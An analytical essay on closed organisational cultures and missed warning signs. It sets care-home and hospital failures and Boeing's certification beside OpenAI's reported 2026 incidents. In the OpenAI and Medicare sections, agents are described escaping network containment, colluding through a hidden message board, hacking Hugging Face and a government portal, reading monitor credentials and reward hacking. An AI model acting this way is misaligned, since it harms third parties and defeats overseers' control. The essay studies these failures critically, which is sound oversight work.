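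Reporting systems are meant to help people see patterns across scattered problems. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety investigators at airlines and hospitals, argues in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that healthcare copied these systems from aviation but left out much of what makes them work. Hospitals urged staff to report as much as possible, then did too little with the reports. Macrae thinks a report is mainly useful as a prompt for an investigation. Someone with the time and skill has to pick out the reports that point to a poorly understood risk, find out what happened and make sure something changes.

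Collecting more reports may not help if there are too few investigators to examine them. Suppose a hospital receives 12,000 reports a year, and its four investigators have 6,400 working hours between them. If a proper investigation takes 60 hours, they can complete about 107, or 0.9% of the total. If a campaign doubles the number of reports, the share falls to 0.45%. The investigators might still do excellent work if they choose the right 107. But if managers judge them by how many reports they close, they will have a reason to choose quick cases and to stop once the immediate problem has gone.

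Macrae's article is an experienced observer's argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the US inspector general's finding that hospitals investigated few of the harmful events they had captured. It also suggests judging an AI developer's monitoring on more than its alerts, which are fairly easy to add. The developer also needs people who will ask why an alert went off and who have the authority to act on the answer.

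### OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's handling of its own agents between May and July 2026 is the best-documented case at an AI developer. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August, gives the fullest account.

Most of the activity involved Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran so that agents could install what they needed without contacting the internet. OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone, but in May, during training, agents began using Artifactory as a message board by leaving files there for other agents to read. Some also found ways to reach the internet through it.

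By late June, agents were doing the same in ExploitGym, an 898-task evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it puts on released products so that it could measure what the underlying model could do, the same reason Anthropic gave for its own tests. Most of the activity came from an internal-only research prototype, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

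| Date (2026) | What there was to see | Who saw it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Nothing |
| About 26 May | An agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal team | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using the message board | On-call staff | The run need not stop |
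| 5–6 July | Artifactory has failed under heavy agent activity, and responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it | Incident responders, whose leaders do not grasp the significance of the agents' communication | Take Artifactory offline, close the known route, rebuild it and tell its manufacturer about the flaw |
| 7 July | No new finding | – | Resume cyber evaluations |
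| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads responders to login details that match ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI's security staff, with Hugging Face | Stop ExploitGym, tell Hugging Face and start containing the agents |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR (2026), which investigated the attack with the non-profit Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined in.

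Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents had carried out the break-in, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

### Fifty-five days from the first sighting

The dates give these intervals:

| From | To | Time |
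|---|---|---|
| First known message, 12 May | Internal team sees the activity, about 26 May | 14 days |
| Internal team sees the activity | Alert of 27 June | 32 days |
| Alert of 27 June | Break-in at Hugging Face begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| Break-in begins | Alert of 19 July | 8 days |
| Internal team sees the activity | OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | 55 days |

Somebody at OpenAI had therefore seen the agents breaking their limits about 46 days before the break-in started, but the company did too little with the information. Nobody at Anthropic, by contrast, knew about its incidents until July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Staff seem to have missed the note of 12 May entirely, whereas somebody witnessed each of the events of late May and 27 June.

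The shortest interval followed the July repairs, which kept the agents contained for about a day at most. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They had a new message board that afternoon.

The final response was also slower than it looks from the dates. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders needed time to work out what was happening, but the agents were getting further into OpenAI's systems in the meantime.

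### What the July repairs left alone

On 5–6 July, the responders found a serious compromise, preserved the evidence, removed the login details that all the agents had shared and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. In Tucker and Edmondson's terms, this was second-order problem solving rather than just a workaround, at least for the software.

But the flaw in the software was only one cause of the compromise. OpenAI's agents had also been looking for flaws to use. Fixing this one did not stop them looking, and they soon found others. After an incident like this, a developer should investigate the agents' behaviour as well as fix the flaw.

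The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a company summary released with the technical report, describes this as a side effect. The erasure was misleading for responders because the disappearance of a conspicuous symptom can look like evidence that a repair has worked, but nobody had dealt with the reason the board existed.

The leaders of the July response might have looked for that reason if they had known about the message board, which on-call responders had identified on 27 June. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. This is a clear example of structural secrecy, since there is no sign that anyone hid the earlier finding.

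The delay also mattered because the model was still in training and kept changing in the meantime. In July, agents rebuilt the message board. OpenAI had trained them while other agents had an unauthorised board and internet access. If the company had closed off both in late May, they would have been available for much less of the model's training. Nobody can say whether the model would then have behaved better in July, but the problem was plausibly easier to solve in May.

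### Behaviour that training had rewarded

After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and evaluations and found that training had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour that led to the breach. A model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well in training. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score.

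During part of one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

Faulty tasks made this worse. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it had no way to open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, but the agent kept trying, and eventually attempted to break into Artifactory. ExploitGym may have contained many more such tasks. Its creators had said that some might be impossible, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. From these figures we can compare the two groups:

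(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Part of this difference may arise because agents spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Either way, the company was repeatedly giving persistent agents tasks they could not finish and no good way to give up.

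No single training attempt of this kind would have prompted an incident report, because each looked like a success or an ordinary failure. The practice itself needed review, as did the daily routine in the children's homes that used pindown. OpenAI knew about the general problem of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer didn't intend. It says it has fixed the vast majority of cases it has observed. Staff were therefore correcting individual cheats while the trend continued to rise, and OpenAI established the trend only afterwards.

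OpenAI says only that rewarding such behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did in its cyber evaluations. To test that properly, the company would have to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it behaved differently. That would be expensive, but without it the evidence is limited to a plausible mechanism and a rising trend.

### Why nobody looked further

OpenAI's decisions between May and July have at least four possible explanations. They could all be partly true, and they fit some dates better than others.

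Staff may have come to regard this sort of behaviour as normal. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists six similar cases that OpenAI published in September. OpenAI had discovered at least three of them on 25 May, about a day before the internal team saw the message board. In one case, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission to answer a routine question. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet just so it could cite it. Responders who trace suspicious activity to a hacking test also tend to think they have found an innocent explanation, which could well account for the advice on 27 June.

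Vaughan's process doesn't explain what happened in July. Leaders who were unaware of the message board can't have come to accept it. When the responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, they closed the route, whereas NASA in the same position revised its limit to fit the damage. The process also requires a series of recorded decisions to accept an anomaly, and OpenAI has described only one, the advice of 27 June.

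OpenAI favours the explanation that no team was clearly responsible for this kind of event. An agent that breaks its limits to finish a task is partly a security problem and partly a flaw in how the model behaves, and different teams handled the two. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, "largely as a research question". A research finding may be well documented in a publication without reaching anyone who can halt a test.

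The same statement concerned agents that had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki from mid-May onwards. OpenAI had not announced the edits because it thought the case resembled ones it had already shared. This reasoning supports both explanations, since the company had grouped a real intrusion on someone else's website with its research examples.

OpenAI has handled at least one such case much more thoroughly. When another internal model took misaligned actions while staff were using it, OpenAI built new monitoring and tested it by replaying some of the original situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. The response on 7 July lacked this kind of check against the original events. In the other case, though, OpenAI recognised the model's behaviour as the problem from the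 start, whereas the July problem first appeared as an outage.

The lack of an owner fits the whole sequence best, because it explains how one team could know in May, another in June, and the leaders still not know in July. We should be a little wary of this explanation, because it is convenient for a company to blame a gap between teams, which is no particular person's fault. It also can't explain the advice of 27 June by itself, since the on-call staff had the alert and a fairly good diagnosis and still judged that the run could continue.

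Schedule pressure could explain that decision and the quick restart. Two employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier and received an answer about the release schedule. Responders opened the security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, a rebuilt Artifactory was running about five and a half hours later, and evaluations resumed the next day. That left little time to ask why agents had sought control of Artifactory. But a team that believes it has found and fixed the fault will also restart quickly. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model, though it was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which did become a product. The company has published nothing that connects these decisions to a schedule, so the case for schedule pressure rests on the reported emails, which came before these events.

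The last explanation is that the signals look clear only because we know what followed. Security staff at a large company deal with many alerts, and OpenAI has not published how many others were open on 27 June or how often similar ones had turned out to be harmless. Hindsight is a fair defence of the team in May, which may have seen only a few agents using an odd trick.

The defence that the danger is clear only in hindsight gets weaker as the incident goes on. Stopping a test does much less harm than a breach, so responders don't need to think a breach is likely before they stop one. If a breach would do 300 times as much harm as a pause, pausing makes sense whenever the chance of a breach is above 1 in 300. OpenAI later halted some training for two weeks, so a large ratio is realistic. By 27 June the responders knew that agents were communicating and moving around the internal network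 in ways nobody had authorised. By 5 July they had found an administrator-level compromise, which would alarm any security team, even one that had never heard of misalignment. The hindsight defence does little to excuse restarting the tests two days later without finding out what the agents had been doing.

### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much it should have done. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In the summary, it says they "should" have, and adds that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and escalated them contributed to the incident. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either, because an earlier response might still have failed, as the July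 repairs did.

The published accounts describe the agents' actions in more detail than the staff's. OpenAI doesn't say which team saw the activity in late May, whether that team told anyone or what answer it got. It gives no reason for the advice on 27 June. It doesn't say whether the responders on 5 July looked up the earlier alert, or who approved the restart and on what evidence. These facts would distinguish between the four explanations. If the team in May wrote a report that a manager rejected because of a deadline, the explanation would be schedule pressure. If the team told nobody because it didn't know whom to tell, the lack of an owner would be the better explanation.

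Outside investigators have not provided the missing information. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July. That period begins after all those early decisions except the restart. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the earlier events.

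OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It says the current version would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is probably true, though OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, which makes the test easier. Staff had already seen the activity in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, so another alert on about 9 July would have helped only if someone had treated it differently from the earlier ones.

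### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI announced stronger safeguards on 18 August. About a month later another agent escaped, and this time the first steps of the review worked well.

During training, the agent was given the task of identifying the author of a blog post from a few biographical clues. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested the limits of its network access and found a gap that let it send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent confirmed the route worked with a question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, some asking for wider web access.

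Teknofilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* reports that the first outside reply arrived at 9:50, a top-priority alert went off at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. The automatic stop then failed, and there was confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Someone stopped it by hand at 12:34, two hours and 29 minutes after the acknowledgement, whereas OpenAI's new escalation rules allow 30 minutes.

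The July break-in had been under way for eight days when an alert exposed it, while the September alert came 12 minutes after the first outside contact. The September events were also much less serious, and OpenAI's monitoring caught them without being prompted by a victim or another company.

The failure came later and was mostly mechanical, since a person already knew about the alert while the run continued. A developer can find such a fault with a drill that sets off a test alert and times how long the run takes to stop. A drill is less likely to reveal that responders will investigate a flaw without examining the agents' behaviour. The confusion over whether to stop the run is more worrying because it resembles what happened on 27 June. On both days, a person knew about the alert, but the run continued because it was unclear whether the evidence justified stopping it.

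OpenAI also found that its monitoring had worked partly by luck. The monitor had underrated other signals from the same run, in some cases because the outside service returned nothing useful and the monitor counted the attempt as a failure. Another detector, which could have spotted the unusual traffic, didn't cover that training environment. Unlike in early July, OpenAI was now looking for weaknesses beyond the one that had let the agent out.

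According to Business Standard, OpenAI also went further in its response, adding two independent blocks, either of which would have closed the gap, and pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had tested the repair. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, although the scoring in this run had correctly penalised the behaviour. That penalty complicates the account of the earlier training runs, because it means an agent can break its limits even when the scoring penalises it for doing so.

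Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, takes the escape as a sign that the August safeguards were insufficient, and containment did fail again. But OpenAI responded more cautiously in September, keeping its most capable models switched off while it checked. After the July outage, it had restarted its tests within two days, relying on a repair it had not tested against the agents.

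## How distance from outsiders keeps practices unexamined

An organisation can lose track of incidents for years because its staff share the habits that cause this. An outsider may find those habits strange, but to challenge them, the outsider has to see them, know what good practice looks like elsewhere and have enough standing to make the organisation answer. No outsider questioned OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026, and hardly anyone outside the company could have known about it.

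### Conditions that remove a source of challenge

CQC links five conditions with closed cultures. Each makes a particular person less likely to object. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from CQC.

| Condition | Whose challenge disappears |
|---|---|
| People live far from their family, friends and community | A sister who drops in on a weekday and sees a bruise |
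| People stay for months or years in an unsuitable place | A resident who remembers being treated better somewhere else |
| Leadership is weak | A manager who walks round and asks why a door is locked |
| Staff lack skills, training or experience | A nurse who has learned another way to calm a distressed patient |
| Staff, residents and families don't talk openly | Anyone with a vague worry who might have compared it with someone else's |

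The conditions also reinforce each other. A family that lives three hours away depends on what staff tell them by phone, and an untrained worker whose manager is never there learns the job from whoever is on shift.

*Closed cultures*, by the regulator CQC, treats a lack of outside oversight as a warning sign. It says the pandemic restrictions increased the risk because they kept out reviewers as well as friends and relatives. It contrasts this with a hospital where two independent patient advocates were based on site and one always attended the Monday community meeting.

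CQC derived these conditions largely from services that had already failed, so they are good reasons to expect less challenge but can't be used to estimate how likely a closed culture is.

### Winterbourne View

Winterbourne View was a private hospital near Bristol for adults with learning disabilities and autism, most of them detained under mental health law. Staff there wrestled patients to the floor, assaulted and taunted them, and used water as a punishment. Flynn (2012) reviewed the case for the local safeguarding board in *Winterbourne View Hospital* and found all of CQC's conditions in some form.

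Patients came from other parts of the country, because NHS bodies bought places there one at a time, at an average of £3,500 a week. The owner, Castlebeck, was based in Darlington, in the north-east of England. The hospital had no registered manager of its own for its last 18 months. Of its 44 planned posts, 31 were for support workers, who had no code of conduct or minimum standard of training. Relatives could visit patients' rooms on the wards at first, but staff later restricted them to a visitors' lounge.

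Even so, the hospital was in regular contact with outsiders.

| Body | What it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Castlebeck | Patients' written complaints, staff misgivings about restraint and a whistleblower's email | Failed to address them |
| South Gloucestershire Council | 40 safeguarding alerts between January 2008 and May 2011, and the email | Handled each alert as a separate case and forwarded the email |
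| Police | 29 contacts, including nine reports of staff harming patients | Secured one conviction, but may have relied too much on the hospital's own account |
| Emergency departments | 78 visits by patients | Mostly treated and discharged them, with no system to flag earlier visits |
| CQC | Notifications required by law, and the email | Did not follow up the notifications or contact the whistleblower |

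On 11 October 2010 the whistleblower, a charge nurse, emailed the acting manager about aggressive colleagues and a delay in getting emergency treatment for a patient with a cut arm. The council received the email on 28 October and sent it to CQC on 29 November. By then, seven weeks after he wrote it, Castlebeck, the council and CQC all had his warning, but none was acting on it. The council believed the acting manager was dealing with it, while CQC assumed that either Castlebeck or the council was speaking to the nurse.

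Patients' accounts counted for little. One man, whom Flynn calls Tom, told his family about abuse he had suffered and seen. When they reported it, the manager replied that Tom would say "anything" to go home.

By handling alerts one by one, the council missed most of what it could have learned from them. Suppose the odds that a hospital is abusive start at 1 to 50, and each alert is only 1.2 times as likely to come from an abusive hospital as from a decent one. One alert hardly changes the odds, so someone who judges each alert afresh will never move far from 1 to 50. But if the alerts are independent, 40 of them together multiply the odds by 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, which makes abuse the likelier explanation by about 29 to 1. The true figure would be lower, because real alerts overlap and an honest hospital may report more of its incidents.

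A BBC reporter finally got a job as a support worker at the hospital and secretly filmed his colleagues for five weeks. The council saw a letter from the programme's producer on 12 May 2011 and held an urgent meeting the next day. The programme aired on 31 May, and the hospital closed on 24 June. According to 4NI, eleven former workers pleaded guilty to almost 40 charges of abuse.

Much of what the film showed, including the misuse of restraint, had already reached the authorities in pieces. But the film let people who had never worked there see an ordinary day and judge it by their own standards. Flynn found Castlebeck's policies impressive on paper, so they had not helped outsiders make that judgement.

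### Explaining bad results at Bristol

Winterbourne View relied on untrained staff, but highly trained people can also stop learning from their results. Weick and Sutcliffe's *Hospitals as cultures of entrapment* (2003) reanalysed children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where surgeons kept operating despite an unacceptably high death rate until the Department of Health intervened. A later inquiry concluded that up to 35 deaths over five years could have been prevented.

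Weick and Sutcliffe's explanation is that the staff were committed to what they were doing. When people publicly choose a course of action they can't easily reverse, they look for reasons why it was right, then interpret new evidence in light of those reasons. A surgeon who has assured parents and colleagues that his unit can do a difficult operation would find it very painful to conclude that it can't. At Bristol, staff put the deaths down to unusually complicated cases and expected their results to improve with experience.

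Both explanations could be true of a good unit, and small numbers make them hard to refute. In an invented example, a unit operates on 50 children a year, and 10% of similar children die elsewhere. The unit should expect five deaths a year. If it has nine, bad luck is a fair explanation, because an average unit would have nine or more in about 6% of years. If it has nine every year for five years, it has 45 deaths instead of the expected 25, and an average unit would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of a total that high. To see this, someone has to add up the deaths over several years and know the 10% figure, which comes from other hospitals.

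NASA's engineers gradually accepted more damage to the O-rings. Bristol's staff, on this account, had a reason why each set of results did not count against them, but never came to see the deaths as acceptable.

Commitment is a plausible explanation but not the only one. Junior staff may have deferred to senior surgeons, and managers may have wanted to keep a prestigious service. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, groups Bristol with several later failures in which organisations discounted warning signs and failed to listen to patients and staff. All of these explanations would predict that pattern, and all imply that the unit needed someone with no stake in the answer to compare its results with those of other hospitals.

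### Boeing and a regulator that relied on it

An outside body can have a clear norm and the power to enforce it, but still depend on the company to tell it what is happening. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. According to Good Morning America, a programme mandated by Congress lets the FAA delegate some of this work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

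The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, relied on just one of two sensors and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. False readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blame Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They attribute the poor oversight to regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. In its preliminary findings (2020), the committee had already criticised the representatives' conflicts of interest and said that Boeing's influence had led FAA managers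 to reject safety concerns from their own technical experts. Business Jet Traveler describes one case in which a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the final report, so its harsher judgements, such as regulatory capture, need support from other sources. But the staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and their central argument does not depend on party politics. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The staff replied that the system was broken if a compliant model could crash twice in five months.

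That is convincing about the rules but less so about delegation. If the rules did not require the right test of MCAS, an FAA engineer might have approved it too. There is also a good case for delegation, since Boeing's engineers know a new Boeing better than anyone the FAA could hire. The concern raised in 2016 is stronger evidence against delegation, because someone working on the FAA's behalf knew about a problem that the FAA did not know about.

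### Models that outsiders never see

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a similar dependence in AI. They say that verifying the safety of frontier models is largely left to the developers or to evaluators the developers contract to test the finished product.

Independent researchers can look for faults in a released model without asking permission, but they can't access one that its developer uses only internally. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. This was partly a prediction when they wrote it, but an unreleased model has since turned out to be behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack.

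Reporting rules may not cover unreleased models. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web points out that this duty begins only when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the main model in the attack. The duty could still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part and became a product, so a regulator might be entitled to a report on Sol's role but not on the main model's.

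California's SB 53 goes further, because it covers internal use and requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But the incidents they must report mostly involve death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so they would probably not have to report an agent that broke into a website and copied some statistics.

Outside assessors can fill some of this gap, but only as far as the companies let them, as the one-week limit on METR's Hugging Face investigation showed. They also need company staff to explain unfamiliar systems, and they can lose that help, as happened when OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact. Assessors who depend on a company for future access have a reason to be careful about what they report, much as Boeing's representatives did, though nothing published suggests that METR softened its findings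 to keep its access.

Developers have good reasons for some confidentiality. A detailed account of a gap in a company's defences could help an attacker, and a competitor could learn a lot from how its model works. But secrecy also makes comparison difficult. A developer that sees only its own logs can't tell whether its agents break out of tests unusually often. The Bristol unit needed figures from other hospitals for the same reason.

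Kierans and colleagues mention a 1932 court case that shows how an outsider can challenge a common practice. An American tugboat without a working radio receiver had lost its cargo. Tugs commonly sailed without one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. A court could similarly reject the excuse that every AI developer left its tests unmonitored. But a court can act only after someone has suffered a loss, discovered who caused it and sued.

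### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an Australian government agency was hacked without knowing it. An OpenAI agent running on an unreleased model was researching public medical spending during an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events, drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of past agent activity that followed the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

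The total delay has two parts:

18 June to 12 August = 55 days before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach

12 August to 10 September = 29 days before it told the agency

55 + 29 = 84 days

The total is 83 days by Australian dates, because it was 19 June in Australia when the breach happened. The 29 days are a minimum, since OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August.

During the 55 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, just as Anthropic had not known about its own incidents. For the next 29 days OpenAI knew, but the agency had no practical way to find out for itself. OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was sensible, because the company was working through a huge number of records and a false alarm would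 have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning and kept checking.

OpenAI also sent its email to an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws. This would be a normal route for a researcher who had spotted a weakness in the portal, but OpenAI's agent had already exploited one. The agency's staff read the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days, so the government caused some of the delay in telling senior officials. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complains about OpenAI's delay but says the investigation will also examine why government systems missed the breach.

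The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He explained that staff had seen a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, KBC reported in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had earlier admitted that it treated misalignment largely as a research question. In both cases, specialists handled a problem in the usual way for their field, although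 other people needed to know about it.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It had also told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which KBC links to new real-time monitoring. The government is considering making such reports compulsory, and OpenAI says it would welcome that.

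### How open AI developers are

AI developers are much more open than Winterbourne View was. They publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found, often including embarrassing behaviour. We know mainly from OpenAI's post-mortem on the Hugging Face attack that its staff had seen warning signs in May. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched its transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. Outsiders can't easily verify that statement, but they can hold the company accountable if it proves false.

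Staff also move between firms and bring different ideas of what is normal. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike joined it after he resigned from OpenAI. Reporters cover both companies closely, and officials have started to demand records. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states have told it to preserve documents.

These are sources of challenge, but they are weaker for unreleased models. Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so an unreleased model may never get one. A post-mortem describes only incidents the company has found and decided to publish. A researcher who moves from one frontier developer to another may find similar habits there, because the companies compete for the same people and sometimes use the same contractors. The BBC could get a reporter onto the ward, but the press depends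 heavily on leaks for news of AI developers' internal tests.

Several of CQC's conditions don't fit these companies. Their employees live among family and friends, and can resign if they dislike what they see. Lack of skill doesn't describe the staff well either. If anything, their expertise makes it harder for outsiders to contradict them, as it may have done at Bristol. Weak leadership fits only partly. OpenAI's critics mostly accuse its leaders of pushing too hard for speed, although nobody there was clearly responsible for dealing with misbehaving agents before July.

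The lack of open engagement and outside oversight is a closer fit for AI developers, but mainly for their internal tests and unreleased models. A developer can publish a great deal about its products while hardly any outsiders see how it runs its tests, just as a care service can have a sub-culture that its visitors never see.

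## Warning signs of a closed culture and how reliable they are

An inspector who spends a day in a care home will rarely see anyone doing something wrong, so CQC trains its inspectors to look for signs that tend to accompany a closed culture. Its list of signs is detailed enough for outsiders to test, and its inspection record gives some idea of how often such signs are wrong.

### Risk factors and warning signs

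CQC separates inherent risk factors from warning signs. An inherent risk factor makes a closed culture more likely to develop, even if the care is excellent today. A warning sign is evidence that a closed culture is developing or already exists. A remote location is a risk factor, for example, while a manager who ignores what visitors tell her is a warning sign. CQC groups both under four headings, and these are some of the main items:

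| Heading | Inherent risk factors | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Poor care, including unlawful restrictions | Residents depend on staff for basic needs, struggle to speak up for themselves or stay for months or years | Staff taunt residents, impose the same restrictions on everyone or use restraint that nobody reviews |
| Weak leadership and management | Managers change often, or many of the staff are friends or relatives | Staff are afraid to speak out, work very long hours or always share shifts with the same people |
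| Poor skills, training and supervision | Turnover is high and the service is always short of staff | Agency workers don't know the residents, and staff get no time to discuss what went wrong |
| Lack of external oversight | The service is isolated, or regional managers cover large areas | Few people visit, and the service is slow to answer CQC or fails to send notifications |

If a service has risk factors, CQC monitors it closely. Its response to warning signs depends on the evidence. If inspectors find that people are being harmed, CQC acts promptly to protect them and considers involving the police. If they find only a risk of harm, CQC tells the provider that a closed culture exists or is developing, and sets a short deadline for changes. If there are concerns but no clear evidence, it keeps monitoring and may bring the next inspection forward. Weightmans' *Spotting a ‘closed culture’*,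 a law firm's summary of the guidance for inspectors, describes the threshold for an extra inspection as low.

Risk factors and warning signs overlap in practice. CQC counts poor governance and a lack of openness between managers and staff as risk factors, though most people would take either as a sign that something had already gone wrong. The Local Government Association's guide for councils cautions that a risk factor doesn't prove that a service has a closed culture, and that a service with no risk factors can still develop one. It advises councils to compare what they hear from residents, families and visiting professionals.

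### Signs in the incident record

Several of CQC's signs concern how a service handles incidents, and these are the easiest to apply to other kinds of organisation. CQC looks for a high or rising number of safeguarding incidents, and for managers who do nothing about problems that staff, relatives or outside agencies have raised. It also reads the notifications that services must send it, looking for missing detail, worrying language and attempts to blame somebody else.

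CQC also compares sources. If a relative tells it about an injury that the home never reported, or the home has recorded an assault by staff as self-harm, the discrepancy is itself a warning sign. Inspectors are supposed to give hints as much weight as open criticism, so a complaint that the food is poor because there is no money for it can count as evidence about the culture.

An incident count can also be suspiciously low. Weightmans notes that hospital inspectors should look for a complete absence of notifications about restraint as well as an increase. Since either a high or a low count can arouse suspicion, inspectors need to know roughly how many incidents a similar service would record.

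In an invented example, care homes of a certain size and type record an average of two falls a month. One such home has recorded none in six months, when we would expect 12. If falls happen independently of each other, the chance of this is e⁻¹², or about 1 in 160,000, so the home is almost certainly failing to record falls or is very unusual. In a much smaller home, we might expect only 1.2 falls in six months. The chance of none is then e⁻¹·², or about 30%, so an inspector can learn very little from an empty record. An average count isn't necessarily reassuring either, because Edmondson's better-led hospital units recorded more errors than the others.

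### Inspections at Whorlton Hall

CQC visited Whorlton Hall repeatedly before *Panorama* exposed the abuse at the hospital in May 2019, so the case is a test of whether inspectors can detect a closed culture.

| Date | CQC's visit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Inspection | The draft report rated the hospital "requires improvement", but CQC did not publish it |
| 2016 | New inspection | Rated "good" |
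| September 2017 | Full inspection | Rated "good" overall and on all five of CQC's main questions |
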